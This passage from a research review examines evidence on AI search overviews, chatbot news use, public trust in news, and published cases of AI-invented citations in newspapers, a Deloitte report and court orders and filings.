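Health answers did much worse in September 2026. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google and got an overview for 96% of them. They estimated that the cited pages supported only 57% of the statements with a citation. For instance, the overview for a parent's question about a child's bumped head included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

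The results of the two studies differ partly because one counted claims and the health study counted statements, which average about 40 words and can contain several claims. If 11% of claims lack support and a statement contains three, then about 30% of statements will contain at least one unsupported claim. The subject probably matters too, and so does the software that did the checking. When that software disagreed with human coders in the health study, it had usually missed support that the humans saw, and the researchers corrected their estimate for this.

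The studies also disagree about the quality of the sources that overviews cite. Xu and colleagues rated the cited sites as more credible than the others on the first page of results. Agnoli and colleagues found the cited pages worse than the top five ordinary results on four of six measures of credibility, with more commercial health sites and fewer public bodies. Both findings can be right, because Google applies especially strict standards when it ranks health pages. Drawing on a wider range of sites can therefore lower the quality of an overview's sources more on health than on sport or entertainment.

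An unsupported statement may still be true, and in the health study, an overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well it matched its sources. To measure accuracy, Agnoli and colleagues had a language model mark the overviews using schemes that physicians had written for each question. The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22% of the overviews contained it.

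An overview also loses points for leaving out something a physician wanted, so a score of 54% of the points doesn't mean that 54% of the answers were right. The questions came from a test of medical conversations and were much longer than a typical search. The researchers also didn't mark the ordinary search results by the same scheme, so a patient who read the top five pages might have learned more or less than from the overview. These limitations don't as easily explain the harmful claims, or the finding that overviews cited no sources 18% of the time on high-risk questions, compared with 6% on low-risk ones.

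The Decoder reports on a test of short factual questions in which Google's overviews became more accurate, but their links supported the correct answers less often. The start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches for the New York Times in October and again in February, after Google had moved the overviews to a newer model. The share of correct answers that a reader couldn't confirm from the links rose from 37% to 56%. In February, about 40 answers in 100 were right and confirmable, 51 were right but not confirmable, and 9 were wrong. Google said the study had "serious holes".

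The newer overviews leave readers who never open the links better informed, but anyone who checks the links will fail to confirm more than half of the correct answers, and may start to doubt true statements or stop checking. Better accuracy can therefore leave people better informed while making it harder for them to judge how much to trust the overviews.

### Where people go for information

AI search answers reduce visits to other sites. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 33%. Users were no more satisfied. Another study they cite compared similar groups without random assignment and estimated that the overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%.

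Publishers also report losing traffic from search. According to the EBU's report, the Financial Times told the Guardian that its visits from search had fallen by 25% to 30%. In a survey by the publishers' group Digital Content Next, the median member had 10% fewer visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier. These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment because search traffic can fall for many reasons, and publishers with large losses have more incentive to announce them.

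In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) used records from a large American panel to follow 4,394 people who began to use a chatbot regularly between August 2023 and January 2024. They compared each person's browsing in the 12 weeks before and after starting with that of people who hadn't yet started. New chatbot users visited more distinct websites each week, and the increase shrank over time but didn't disappear. Their use of search engines rose briefly and then declined.

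This increase is the opposite of what we would expect if chatbots simply replaced the web. But people may take up a chatbot because they have a difficult project, such as a house move or a dissertation, that would have sent them to more websites anyway. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that chatbots caused the increase. The period studied is also early. Few chatbots could search the web well in 2023, so users had more reason to look for themselves.

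The researchers also recorded 226 people's browsing in detail from May 2025. Among those who used chatbots, only about 8% of browsing sessions involved a chatbot.

| Type of session (chatbot users) | Average number of sites visited |
|---|---|
| Search engine and chatbot | 20.8 |
| Search engine only | 17.1 |
| Chatbot only | about 6 |

Chatbot-only sessions covered far fewer sites than search-only sessions, but they were also shorter. Once the researchers adjusted for length and compared sessions from the same person, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Sessions that combined chatbot and search still covered about two more sites than search-only sessions.

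In the same data, people visited more sites in sessions where an AI Overview appeared, which seems to contradict the field experiment. The most likely explanation is that Google shows overviews for the kinds of questions that lead people to visit more sites anyway. The experiment avoids this problem by assigning overviews at random, so it is more reliable evidence of their effect on clicks. A person could also skip one link because the overview answered her question, then use the time she saved to visit several other sites.

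The number of sites people visit is a poor measure of how much they learn, since six visits to online shops raise it more than an hour with one good encyclopaedia article. Readers who click less miss something only when the page would have taught them what the summary left out. Publishers are more certain to lose from fewer clicks. Xu and colleagues found that at least half of the pages cited in AI Overviews carry advertising, and the travel blog The Planet D closed after losing 90% of its traffic. If enough careful publishers closed, people who never use AI would also have fewer reliable sources, much as the models of knowledge collapse predict.

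### How much newspaper text do machines write?

Language models also add to the supply of text. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers, which found that AI had written about 9% of new articles in whole or in part. The newspapers rarely disclosed this, and AI use was most common at small local outlets.

Any such estimate depends on a detector's mistakes. Some human articles will set it off, and some machine-written ones will escape it. If a detector flags 9% of articles, the true share is

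(9% − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The rates below are invented to show how much this matters.

| False alarms among human articles | Machine-written articles detected | True share of machine-written articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 9.0% |
| 5% | 90% | 4.7% |
| 8% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 60% | 13.6% |

When a detector flags 9% of articles as machine-written, even a modest false alarm rate can account for most of those flags, because human-written articles are so much more numerous. Researchers can measure that rate by running the detector on articles from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which people wrote. The detection rate is harder to measure because it falls when an editor rewrites the machine's text, and nobody has a reliable list of articles produced this way.

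Estimates for the whole web also depend on whether they count the pages published or the pages read. A site can publish a million machine-written pages that nobody opens, so machines may write a far larger share of new pages than of the pages people read. What people read matters more for whether language models leave users less well informed, but the number of machine-written pages may matter for whether the models erode trust.

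None of these estimates measures how much of the text is false. A local paper may use a model to turn a match report or a weather bulletin into an article and get every fact right. Under the earlier argument about lost cues, average trust should fall only if unreliable articles become more common, and a count of machine-written articles can't show whether they have. But readers who discover that their local paper has been using AI without telling them may trust its other articles less, including the ones its reporters wrote.

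### From an error rate to what people know

Chatbots that decline fewer questions can give both more false answers and more correct ones. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* describes NewsGuard's test of how chatbots respond to false news stories. The chatbots repeated the falsehood 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If the remaining answers rejected the false story, correct responses rose from 51% to 65%. Someone who believed every answer would then have gained 14 more true beliefs per 100 questions in 2025 than in 2024, and 17 more false ones.

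Again, whether that person would be worse informed depends on where she would have looked after a refusal. An error rate can't settle this without a comparable figure for the alternative. NPR's test included such a figure. Suzgun and colleagues also wanted to give their questions to human readers but couldn't organise it in time.

The questions in an audit also differ from the ones people ask. In the browsing records Gholami and colleagues collected, about two thirds of chatbot conversations were requests for information. Most of these were for an explanation or a summary, and only about 4% were plain factual questions. Audits favour factual questions because a marker can check the answers. A chatbot may summarise a document the user supplies more reliably than it reports this morning's news, but its explanations can mislead in ways that a marker with an answer key would miss.

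The same model can do badly in an audit and still inform its users as well as a search engine does. The EBU's journalists found a significant issue in 36% of ChatGPT's answers at a time when its free version ran on GPT-4o. The UK AI Security Institute's trials also included GPT-4o, and chatbot users in those trials learned about as much on political subjects as people who searched the web. The trials avoided breaking news, which favours the chatbot in this comparison. But an answer that misquotes a minister can still get nine other facts right, and people who search the web come across errors too.

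## Surveys of use and trust

Unlike audits and experiments, surveys can estimate how many people get information from chatbots and whether the public trusts the news less than it did before chatbots arrived. But the results depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how they word the questions.

### How many people ask AI for information

The Digital News Report is an annual online survey by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. The 2026 edition, published in June, covers 48 markets, most of them countries. Its chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% of people called AI their main source of news. According to Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, weekly use doubled to 12% in Greece and 14% in South Korea, but stayed at 4% in the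 UK and 6% in the United States.

Far more people ask AI for other kinds of information than for news. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of nine countries between 14 August and 28 September 2026 for *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026). In the six countries with figures for all three years, 38% had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. Only 9% had used it for news.

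Many people also read AI text without choosing to. Simon (2026), the survey's lead author, reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 57% of its respondents had seen or used an AI search answer in the past week.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked US adults from 24 to 30 August 2026 how often they get news from chatbots "like ChatGPT or Gemini". *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 3% said often, 12% sometimes, 20% rarely and 65% never. The share who said at least sometimes was 15%, compared with 9% in 2025. The Digital News Report's figure for the US is lower, at 6%, partly because it counts only weekly use, while Pew's "sometimes" could include someone who asks a chatbot about the news once a month.

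Two questions in the same survey can produce different estimates of chatbot use. Luettgau and colleagues, who ran the British trials comparing chatbots with web search, also surveyed 2,499 UK adults in the four days after the general election of 4 July 2024. Asked where they had got political information over the previous four weeks, 9% of respondents named chatbots, far fewer than named television (54%) or newspapers (27%). Asked what they had used a chatbot for before the election, 32% of chatbot users said current affairs and political issues, or about 13% of eligible voters. The second question is broader, since a person can ask about a war abroad without thinking of it as help with a vote, so the 13% is better read as an upper estimate of how many people used chatbots to decide how to vote.

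### Trust in chatbots among users and everyone else

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of trust by subject. It reports a survey of 2,002 adults in December 2025. Participants rated how much they trusted the accuracy of information from six sources, including chatbots, experts, online search, and newspapers and television, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". Each person answered for two subjects, picked at random from six.

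Between 63% and 71% of respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat on elections, health, legal matters, climate change and public services, but only 38% did on personal relationships. On every subject, respondents trusted chatbots more than newspapers and television, and less than experts or online search.

The table sets the election figure beside others from the same period and from 2024.

| Survey | People | Opinion | Share |
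|---|---|---|---|
| Digital News Report 2026 | Everyone | Trust news from chatbots | 20% |
| Digital News Report 2026 | Chatbot users | Trust news from chatbots | 44% |
| Digital News Report 2026 | Non-users | Trust news from chatbots | 17% |
| Digital News Report 2026 | Everyone in the UK | Trust chatbots' answers | 6% |
| Simon and colleagues | People who had used AI for news | Trust the answers | 72% |
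| Enock and Margetts | UK adults, mostly chatbot users | Trust chatbots on elections at least somewhat | 63% |
| Luettgau and colleagues | UK adults who had used chatbots for political information | Found them accurate | 87% |

In Britain alone, the share runs from 6% to 87%. Much of this variation comes from differences in who answered. About nine in ten people don't use chatbots for news, so the Digital News Report's overall figure of 20% is close to the figure for non-users and mainly reflects the opinions of people with little or no experience of what they are judging.

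Wording also affects the answers. Simon points out that many people have no clear view on whether AI output is trustworthy. They can say so on a scale with a neutral midpoint, but on the four-point scale that Enock and Margetts used they have to lean one way, and "somewhat" is an easy answer to give. This can't explain the whole gap, because 16% of Enock and Margetts's participants trusted chatbots "very much" on elections, still well above 6%.

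The remaining difference is probably due in large part to the sample. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. 93% of their participants had used a chatbot, and about 68% used one at least weekly. They cite a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that put weekly use among the British public at 35%. We can roughly correct for this. If regular users have four times the odds of trusting chatbots, which is in the middle of the range the study found, then the 67% overall trust on health would correspond to about 77% among regular users and 46% among everyone else. If only 35% of people were regular users, overall trust would be about 57%.

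Regular use was by far the strongest predictor of trust, and the report describes regular users as "between 3.27 and 4.54 times more likely" to trust chatbots. Those figures are odds ratios from logistic regressions, and when trust is common, an odds ratio is larger than the ratio of likelihoods. In the health example, regular users have four times the odds of trusting chatbots but are only about 1.7 times as likely to trust them.

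This doesn't show that using chatbots makes people trust them. People may come to trust a chatbot after it gives them good answers, or they may start using one because they already trust it. The Digital News Report offers some support for the second explanation, since it found that trust and use are much more closely correlated for chatbots than for social media, both between countries and between individuals. The Reuters Institute suggests that this is because people open a chatbot for news on purpose, while they come across news on social media by accident and may keep scrolling whether they trust it or not. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, since people who try a chatbot and find it useless will stop using it and no longer be counted as users.

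### Convenience and noticed errors

In the nine-country survey, 64% of people said they use AI because it gives faster and easier answers, and 56% because they can interact with it in ordinary language. Only 21% said they got more reliable information from AI than from other sources. Simon concludes that trust isn't central to why people use these systems. But the other 79% don't necessarily think AI is unreliable. Someone who considers a chatbot and a search engine equally accurate may as well pick the faster one, and would give convenience as the reason. In the same survey, 75% of users trusted the answers they got to factual questions and 76% trusted the answers to requests for advice, which fits this explanation.

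Whether AI leaves people less well informed depends partly on which sources it replaces, because convenience can draw people away from better ones. People who use AI for information told Simon and colleagues that they now use news and search engines less, with a larger drop for search. The experiments suggest that people who mostly replace web searches with a chatbot will learn about as many simple facts as before, though perhaps in less depth. They may lose more if the chatbot replaces a careful newspaper.

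None of these surveys measured the accuracy of the answers each person got from a model, so researchers can't use them to tell whether high trust is overreliance.

Pew asked about mistakes, and 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots said they see inaccurate information there at least sometimes. This is moderately good news, because people can adjust their trust only to errors they notice. It also suggests that many users treat chatbots as useful but fallible, which would explain why they keep asking after noticing errors. But people can report only the mistakes they recognised, and the most harmful errors are the ones they believed. They may also have counted true statements that they took for errors. The 57% therefore doesn't measure how often chatbots are wrong, and a rise in it could mean that chatbots had got worse or that their users had become more careful.

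Knowing more about AI seems to make people slightly more cautious. Simon and colleagues tested AI literacy by asking each person to judge some of a set of 52 true-or-false statements. People who scored higher tended to have heard of more AI systems. But among people equally aware of the systems, high scorers used and trusted them slightly less, mainly because they knew more about AI's limitations. They seem to be matching their trust to what AI can do, although the differences are small and the survey can't show that teaching people about AI's limitations would change their behaviour.

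### What people say they check

In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), half of those who had seen AI search answers said they trusted them, and many said they checked answers about subjects such as health and politics. People may overstate how often they check, because surveys are least reliable about habits that people think they ought to have. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants said they had relied on linked sources about twice as often as they opened one.

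The same caution applies to what people say about following links. In the 27 markets where the Digital News Report covered this question, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. Most of this gap exists because few people use chatbots for news. Only 9% of respondents in these markets did, so somewhat under half of those users say they click through always or often. The Reuters Institute, which publishes the report, warns that the figures may be too high or too low, because people forget what they did and like to give a respectable answer.

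Their reasons for clicking are more informative, because people can compare their own motives without having to count anything. Among those who click through from chatbots, 51% said they want more detail, compared with 59% of those who click from search engines and 60% from social media. Chatbot users were more likely than the others to say they click to verify the news or learn about its source, so some evidently still have doubts despite the fluent prose. But people who never feel that doubt don't click, so these responses can't show whether users doubt the answers that deserve it.

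Surveys also miss AI that people don't recognise. Someone who doesn't realise that a model wrote the paragraph at the top of a search page won't report having seen an AI search answer. Others may report AI where there was none. In the British newsletter experiment, nearly half the readers who saw an uncredited agency photograph did so. The 57% figure for people who reported seeing AI search answers could therefore be too high or too low.

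### Trust in news before and after ChatGPT

Surveys are the only source that covers enough years to show whether trust in shared information has fallen since chatbots appeared. The Digital News Report asks people whether they agree that "you can trust most news most of the time". In 2026, 37% agreed, the lowest share since 2015, and 62% were worried about false information online. Both figures fit the claim that language models erode trust, but results from earlier years complicate that interpretation. The report's fieldwork takes place at the start of each year, so the 2023 survey was the first after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022.

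| Edition | Trust most news most of the time | Chatbots at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44% | Not in wide use |
| 2019 | 42% | Not in wide use |
| 2020 | 38% | Not in wide use |
| 2021 | 44% | Not in wide use |
| 2022 | 42% | Not in wide use |
| 2023 | 40% | ChatGPT about two months old |
| 2024 | 40% | Spreading quickly |
| 2025 | 40% | 7% use them weekly for news |
| 2026 | 37% | 10% use them weekly for news |

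Trust fell by four points between 2019 and 2020, then rose by six points during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. By early 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long, it had fallen by four points again. Factors other than language models can therefore move the average by as much as it moved in the latest year. Changes within a single country can be even larger. In the UK, trust dropped from 51% in 2015 to 28% in 2020, a period that included the Brexit referendum and a bitter general election.

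The strongest evidence here against a large and rapid effect on trust comes from the years just after ChatGPT's release. Trust stayed at 40% from 2023 to 2025, although weekly use of generative AI in six countries rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025. A slow effect could still have been building, or something else could have raised trust enough to offset a decline.

The three-point fall in trust in the latest year is too large to be sampling error. With about 2,000 people surveyed in each market, chance would move the average across 48 markets by less than half a point. But the rise in chatbot use for news is too small to explain the fall directly. The share of people using chatbots for news each week grew by three percentage points. If 40% of these new users had trusted the news and all of them stopped, overall trust would fall by only 1.2 points. The rest of the fall would require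 nearly two thirds of the existing users who trusted the news to stop trusting it too.

Chatbots could still have contributed less directly. By late summer 2026, 51% of people in the six countries used generative AI every week for some purpose, so a six-point fall in trust among them would lower the national average by about three points. People may also trust the news less because they know machines can write it. In Simon and colleagues' survey, 12% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI and 19% with news made mostly by AI under human oversight, compared with 67% for news made by people. About a quarter had seen a label in the past week saying AI had helped to make some content. Such labels could lead even people who never use chatbots to trust their usual newspaper less.

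People may also be interpreting the question differently. When asked about "most news", a person who thought of newspapers and television in 2015 might now think of videos, influencers and AI summaries. Her reported trust could then fall even if she trusts her newspaper as much as before. The survey has also grown from 37 markets in 2018 to 48, so part of any long-run change reflects which countries joined.

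### Comparing countries

In three countries that make a useful comparison, the Digital News Report for 2026 does not show trust in news falling most where people took up chatbots fastest. That pattern would be expected if chatbots lowered trust.

| Country | Weekly use of chatbots for news since 2025 | Trust in news since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Doubled | Steady |
| United Kingdom | No growth (4%) | Fell |
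| United States | No growth (6%) | Fell |

This is the opposite of what a simple claim that chatbots erode trust would predict. Something other than growing use of chatbots for news must have lowered trust in Britain and America, and the new users in Spain didn't cause trust to collapse there. Without an explanation for these countries, the global fall in trust isn't proof that chatbots erode it.

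The comparison can't rule out an effect, though. Political or economic changes might have raised trust in Spain by two points while chatbots lowered it by two, and a survey would show no change. To tell, we would need to know what would have happened without chatbots, and comparing three countries with different politics and media doesn't show that.

The surveys are also too small to detect a modest effect within a country. With about 2,000 people a year and trust near 40%, a change of less than about three points from one year to the next could easily be chance. If use in a country doubled from 5% to 10%, and half of the new users who trusted the news stopped doing so, national trust would fall by one point, and the survey would probably record it as steady. The effect on those new users would still be very large. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* quiz changed trust in the newspaper by far less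 than that.

Another weakness is that people in Britain and America also encounter AI. In the United States, 49% of people use generative AI weekly, and anyone there can come across an AI search answer or a news story about fakes. If awareness of AI reduces trust, as the argument about lost cues implies, then growth in chatbot use for news is the wrong thing to compare. The British figures fit that argument, since very few people there trust chatbots' answers and trust in news fell anyway, but they fit equally well with a fall unrelated to AI.

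Distrust may also lead people to chatbots. About a third of those who use chatbots for news have asked one to assess a news source's reliability. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, which score low on press freedom, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. A survey could therefore find more chatbot use in countries with less trust in news even if chatbots had not lowered anyone's trust. In Turkey, asking a chatbot about a government-friendly newspaper might even leave readers better informed, provided the chatbot assesses the newspaper accurately.

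Comparing chatbot users with non-users raises a similar problem. Among people who are extremely interested in news, 19% use chatbots to get it, compared with 7% of those who aren't very interested. The figure is 16% on the far left and 15% on the far right. Keen readers may trust the news more than average, while people at the political extremes may trust it less. A simple comparison would mix these differences with any effect of the chatbots, and it isn't obvious which way the result would be biased.

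A better test would compare the change in chatbot use with the change in trust across all 48 markets, after allowing for events such as elections. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would be better still, but it would measure only the effect of using a chatbot. News about AI fakes reaches both users and non-users, so if it lowers trust equally in both groups, comparing them will not detect that effect.

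## Reported cases of invented facts in trusted publications

Newspapers, consultants and judges have published facts invented by language models, so even people who never use a chatbot can read them. Believing them leaves readers less well informed, and readers who later learn of the error may trust the publisher less.

### A reading list of imaginary books

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed "Heat Index", a supplement about summer activities. Its reading list recommended *Nightshade Market*, a novel by Min Jin Lee set in Seoul's underground economy. Lee is a real novelist but has written no such book. Bauder (2025) reported in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* that more than half the titles on the list were fake. The freelance writer responsible had used AI for research and hadn't checked what it produced.

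The writer, who trusted the model's output, worked for King Features, a company that sells comics, columns and supplements to newspapers. King Features trusted the writer. It forbids the use of AI to create material and said the writer hadn't disclosed it. The Sun-Times trusted King Features. A spokesman for the newspaper's owner, quoted by Willison (2025), said that nobody there had reviewed the supplement and that the company had not historically reviewed such inserts, "mainly because it's coming from a newspaper publisher".

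Readers saw only the newspaper's name. The owner's chief executive later called it "unacceptable" that the paper hadn't told readers the section came from outside its newsroom, according to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List*. This weakens the argument that readers can rely on a publisher's name once good prose is no longer a sign of care, because the name is a useful cue only if somebody at the newspaper has read the text.

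Readers found the mistake. The supplement appeared in Philadelphia on 15 May and in Chicago on 18 May, and by 20 May people were sharing a photograph of the list on social media, according to NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*. The Sun-Times apologised the same day. Both papers removed the supplement from their digital editions, and the Sun-Times didn't charge subscribers for that Sunday's paper.

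The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that an article on hammocks in the same supplement had journal references that were apparently invented or impossible to verify. The article got much less attention than the invented books, but it may have been more likely to leave someone with a false belief, because anyone who tries to buy *Nightshade Market* soon discovers that it doesn't exist, while few people look up the journals an article cites.

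### A consultant's report with invented references

In December 2024 the Australian government hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. According to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*, the report appeared on 4 July 2025 and found widespread problems with the system. Neither Deloitte nor the department that published the report noticed that some of the research it cited didn't exist.

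Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem because Deloitte's report credited his colleagues with work they hadn't done. The Australian press reported his concerns in August. A corrected version went online on a Friday in early October, just before a long weekend (RealKM, *Deloitte AI report*, 2025). It disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model, and it no longer contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The reference list had shrunk from 141 sources to 127. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee.

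Deloitte wrote in the new version that the changes didn't affect its findings or recommendations, and the department agreed (Fortune, 2025). Rudge told a newspaper that nobody could trust the recommendations, according to *Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report*. Deloitte could be right about its conclusions if it based them on its own examination of the system and added the references only for support. But readers of the July version couldn't have known that, and would have thought the conclusions better supported than they were. Invented references can therefore lead readers to rely too much on a report even if its recommendations are all sensible.

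### A judge's order

The case with the most serious consequences began on 20 July 2025, when Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) summarises the errors that an appeals court later listed in his order. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed four phrases to the law that are not in it, and cited statements from four people who may not exist.

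Wingate (2025) explained in a letter to the courts' administrators that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search product, to help draft the order from public documents. Drafts normally went through several reviews and a citation check, but somebody had issued this one by mistake before any of these steps. Unlike the Sun-Times, the judge's office had suitable checks, but they failed because a document could be issued without going through them.

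The state's lawyers pointed out the errors after two days, and the court replaced the order the next day. But the new version still cited a case that doesn't exist, as the local news organisation Mississippi Today reported that month. The court also removed the original from public view and refused the state's request to restore it as a superseded order. Wingate said he didn't want anyone to cite it by mistake. Labelling it as superseded would have removed most of that risk and kept the evidence public. The appeals judges called themselves "lucky" that the state's lawyers had attached a copy of the original to a later motion.

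In October 2025, Wingate confirmed the use of AI after the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee asked about it. Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reported that a second federal judge, in New Jersey, admitted at the same time that an intern had used ChatGPT for a decision the judge had since withdrawn.

A year later the appeals court cancelled Wingate's longer-lasting order against the law and gave the case to another judge, without deciding whether the law is constitutional. The invented facts don't fully explain the outcome, because the court also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents. Still, both sides had spent 15 months arguing over orders that the new judge must now reconsider.

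### Invented precedents in court filings

Lawyers and members of the public have also submitted invented precedents to judges. In the best-known case, Mata v. Avianca, two American lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. Charlotin records in *AI Hallucination Cases* that when the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned these citations, the two lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written the copies too. The lawyers had checked the model's answer by asking the same model again, which gave them no independent confirmation.

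In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whom ChatGPT had named as an author of the fake decisions. A New York judge warned in 2026 that fake opinions could also harm the reputation of the courts they name, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

Later cases involve people whom courts have more reason to trust. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes one in which a barrister in a $21 million dispute between oil companies relied on an invented ruling by a senior judge. In a High Court dispute, a senior Crown prosecutor also cited an invented case. The Guardian, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’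 in court?* (2026), understood that it came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, so a ban on chatbots might not have prevented the mistake.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, had found 2,334 court cases worldwide involving AI-invented material by late November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). In nearly all of them, a court found or implied that somebody had relied on a model's inventions, so the database mainly lists inventions that somebody caught. Courts are unusually good at catching them because the other side gains by exposing a false citation.

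Charlotin's count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, which he attributes largely to better models and tools. The decline may shrink as more cases are added. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May. If the quarterly figures go by the date of each decision, it now lists roughly 1,630 cases decided by that day, so about one in ten of them was added later. The third-quarter count is 86 lower than the first, and late additions could make up much of that difference.

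### Which inventions come to light

| Publication | Who found the inventions | How they could tell | Time to first correction or apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun-Times supplement | Readers | Well-known authors hadn't written the books | 2 days |
| Deloitte's report | A legal academic | It credited his colleagues with work they hadn't done | 13 weeks |
| Wingate's order | The state's lawyers | It named the wrong parties to their own case | 3 days |

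In all three cases, people outside the institution found the errors after publication. They could do this because each invention named a book, a scholar or a party that somebody already knew about. A false statement with no name attached, such as an outdated benefit rate, is much harder to notice, but audits of chatbots find many errors of this kind. The known cases are therefore mostly inventions that are easy to expose, which makes them a poor sample of what models get wrong in print.

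Some invented facts may not come from language models. In 2026 an American judge found that the federal health department had based its teenage pregnancy policy on citations that don't exist, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). A false citation is a reason to suspect a model, but people also garble and invent references. Even Charlotin's database includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call.

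### Why nobody can calculate a rate

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, an article by Clio, a company that sells software to lawyers, compares an earlier version of Charlotin's count with the about 40 million American cases filed since the start of 2023 and finds one documented hallucination for every 41,000 cases. Clio says the true number is almost certainly higher because some false citations go unnoticed.

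The comparison also includes cases in which nobody used AI or cited a precedent. Suppose that courts catch one invention in ten, and that people use AI for legal research in one case in 20. The rate of one in 41,000 would then rise to about one in 200 among the cases that used AI. Both assumptions are hypothetical, and nobody has good figures to replace them. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that it didn't systematically track what judges do about filings with suspected AI errors.

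Publicity can also distort the numbers. If news coverage leads judges to check twice as many citations, the count of known cases could double without any increase in false citations. Journalists prefer striking mistakes to dull ones, and a list of imaginary novels is funny and easy to explain. Charlotin gave four or five interviews a week during the database's first six months, yet he told Robert that he doesn't think "there are that many cases, all things considered".

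### Two ways to read a correction

A correction can reassure readers that somebody is checking, or show them that the source makes mistakes. Their reaction depends on how many errors they think go uncorrected. If a newspaper publishes ten corrections in a year, a reader who believes it corrects nine out of ten serious errors will conclude that it made about 11, while a reader who believes it corrects one in ten will conclude that it made 100.

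These cases lend a little support to both views. Readers, scholars, opposing lawyers and reporters exposed the inventions, so the wider system for catching errors worked. But the publishers' own checks had missed them, so a reader could reasonably trust those publishers less. The Sun-Times apologised and explained what had happened, which helped readers judge how far to trust its supplements. Deloitte's quiet replacement of its report and the removal of Wingate's order made that kind of judgement harder.

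Nobody seems to have measured trust in the newspapers or courts involved before and after the mistakes, but many people assumed that it had suffered. Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) reports that the newspaper's union said its members were "horrified" after working hard to build trust with their communities. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* states that errors like those of the two judges cast doubt on the accuracy of courts' decisions. King Features said that only two newspapers had used the supplement, so researchers could have compared cancellations at those papers with cancellations at similar ones.

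If trust did fall, part of the fall may have been justified. Readers would be right to become warier of unsigned supplements, but would probably be overreacting if they stopped believing the paper's own reporters. A scandal can also make a source more reliable. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and his staff attach printed copies of all the cases it cites. If those checks work, anyone who trusts his orders less because of the scandal will be doing so just as the orders have become more accurate.
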